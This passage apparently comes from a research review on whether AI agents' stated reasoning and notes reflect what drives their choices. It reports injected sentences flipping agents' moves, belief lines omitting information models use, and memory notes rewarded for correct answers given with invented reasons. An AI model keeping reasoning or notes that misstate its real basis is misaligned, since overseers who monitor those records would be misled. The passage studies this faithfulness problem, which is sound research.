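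However, the text can also change the agent's decision. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent switched to that move every time its confidence in its first choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Editing the activations was much less effective. Pushing them in the direction associated with another move succeeded 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. Replacing the whole vectors for the last 12 tokens at the most effective layer succeeded in 20.8% of cases. One possible reason is that later tokens can still attend to the unedited cached entries for all the earlier reasoning.

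Belief lines might also omit information the agent uses. In HiddenGames, when the belief line of the small Qwen3-VL model trained on actions alone named a single possibility, the model answered on 66% of turns if the evidence left only one possibility and on 32% if it left several. This suggests that the model had information about the evidence that its line left out. But on the tabletop games, pooled over three models, the two rates were almost identical at about 78.5%, so the difference may come from mixing different games.

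A note can be useful without being true. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer doesn't directly require the memory to be faithful to its sources. In MemAgent, a note that gives the right answer for an invented reason gets the same reward as one that records the evidence. The false reason would cause a problem only if a later question depended on it.
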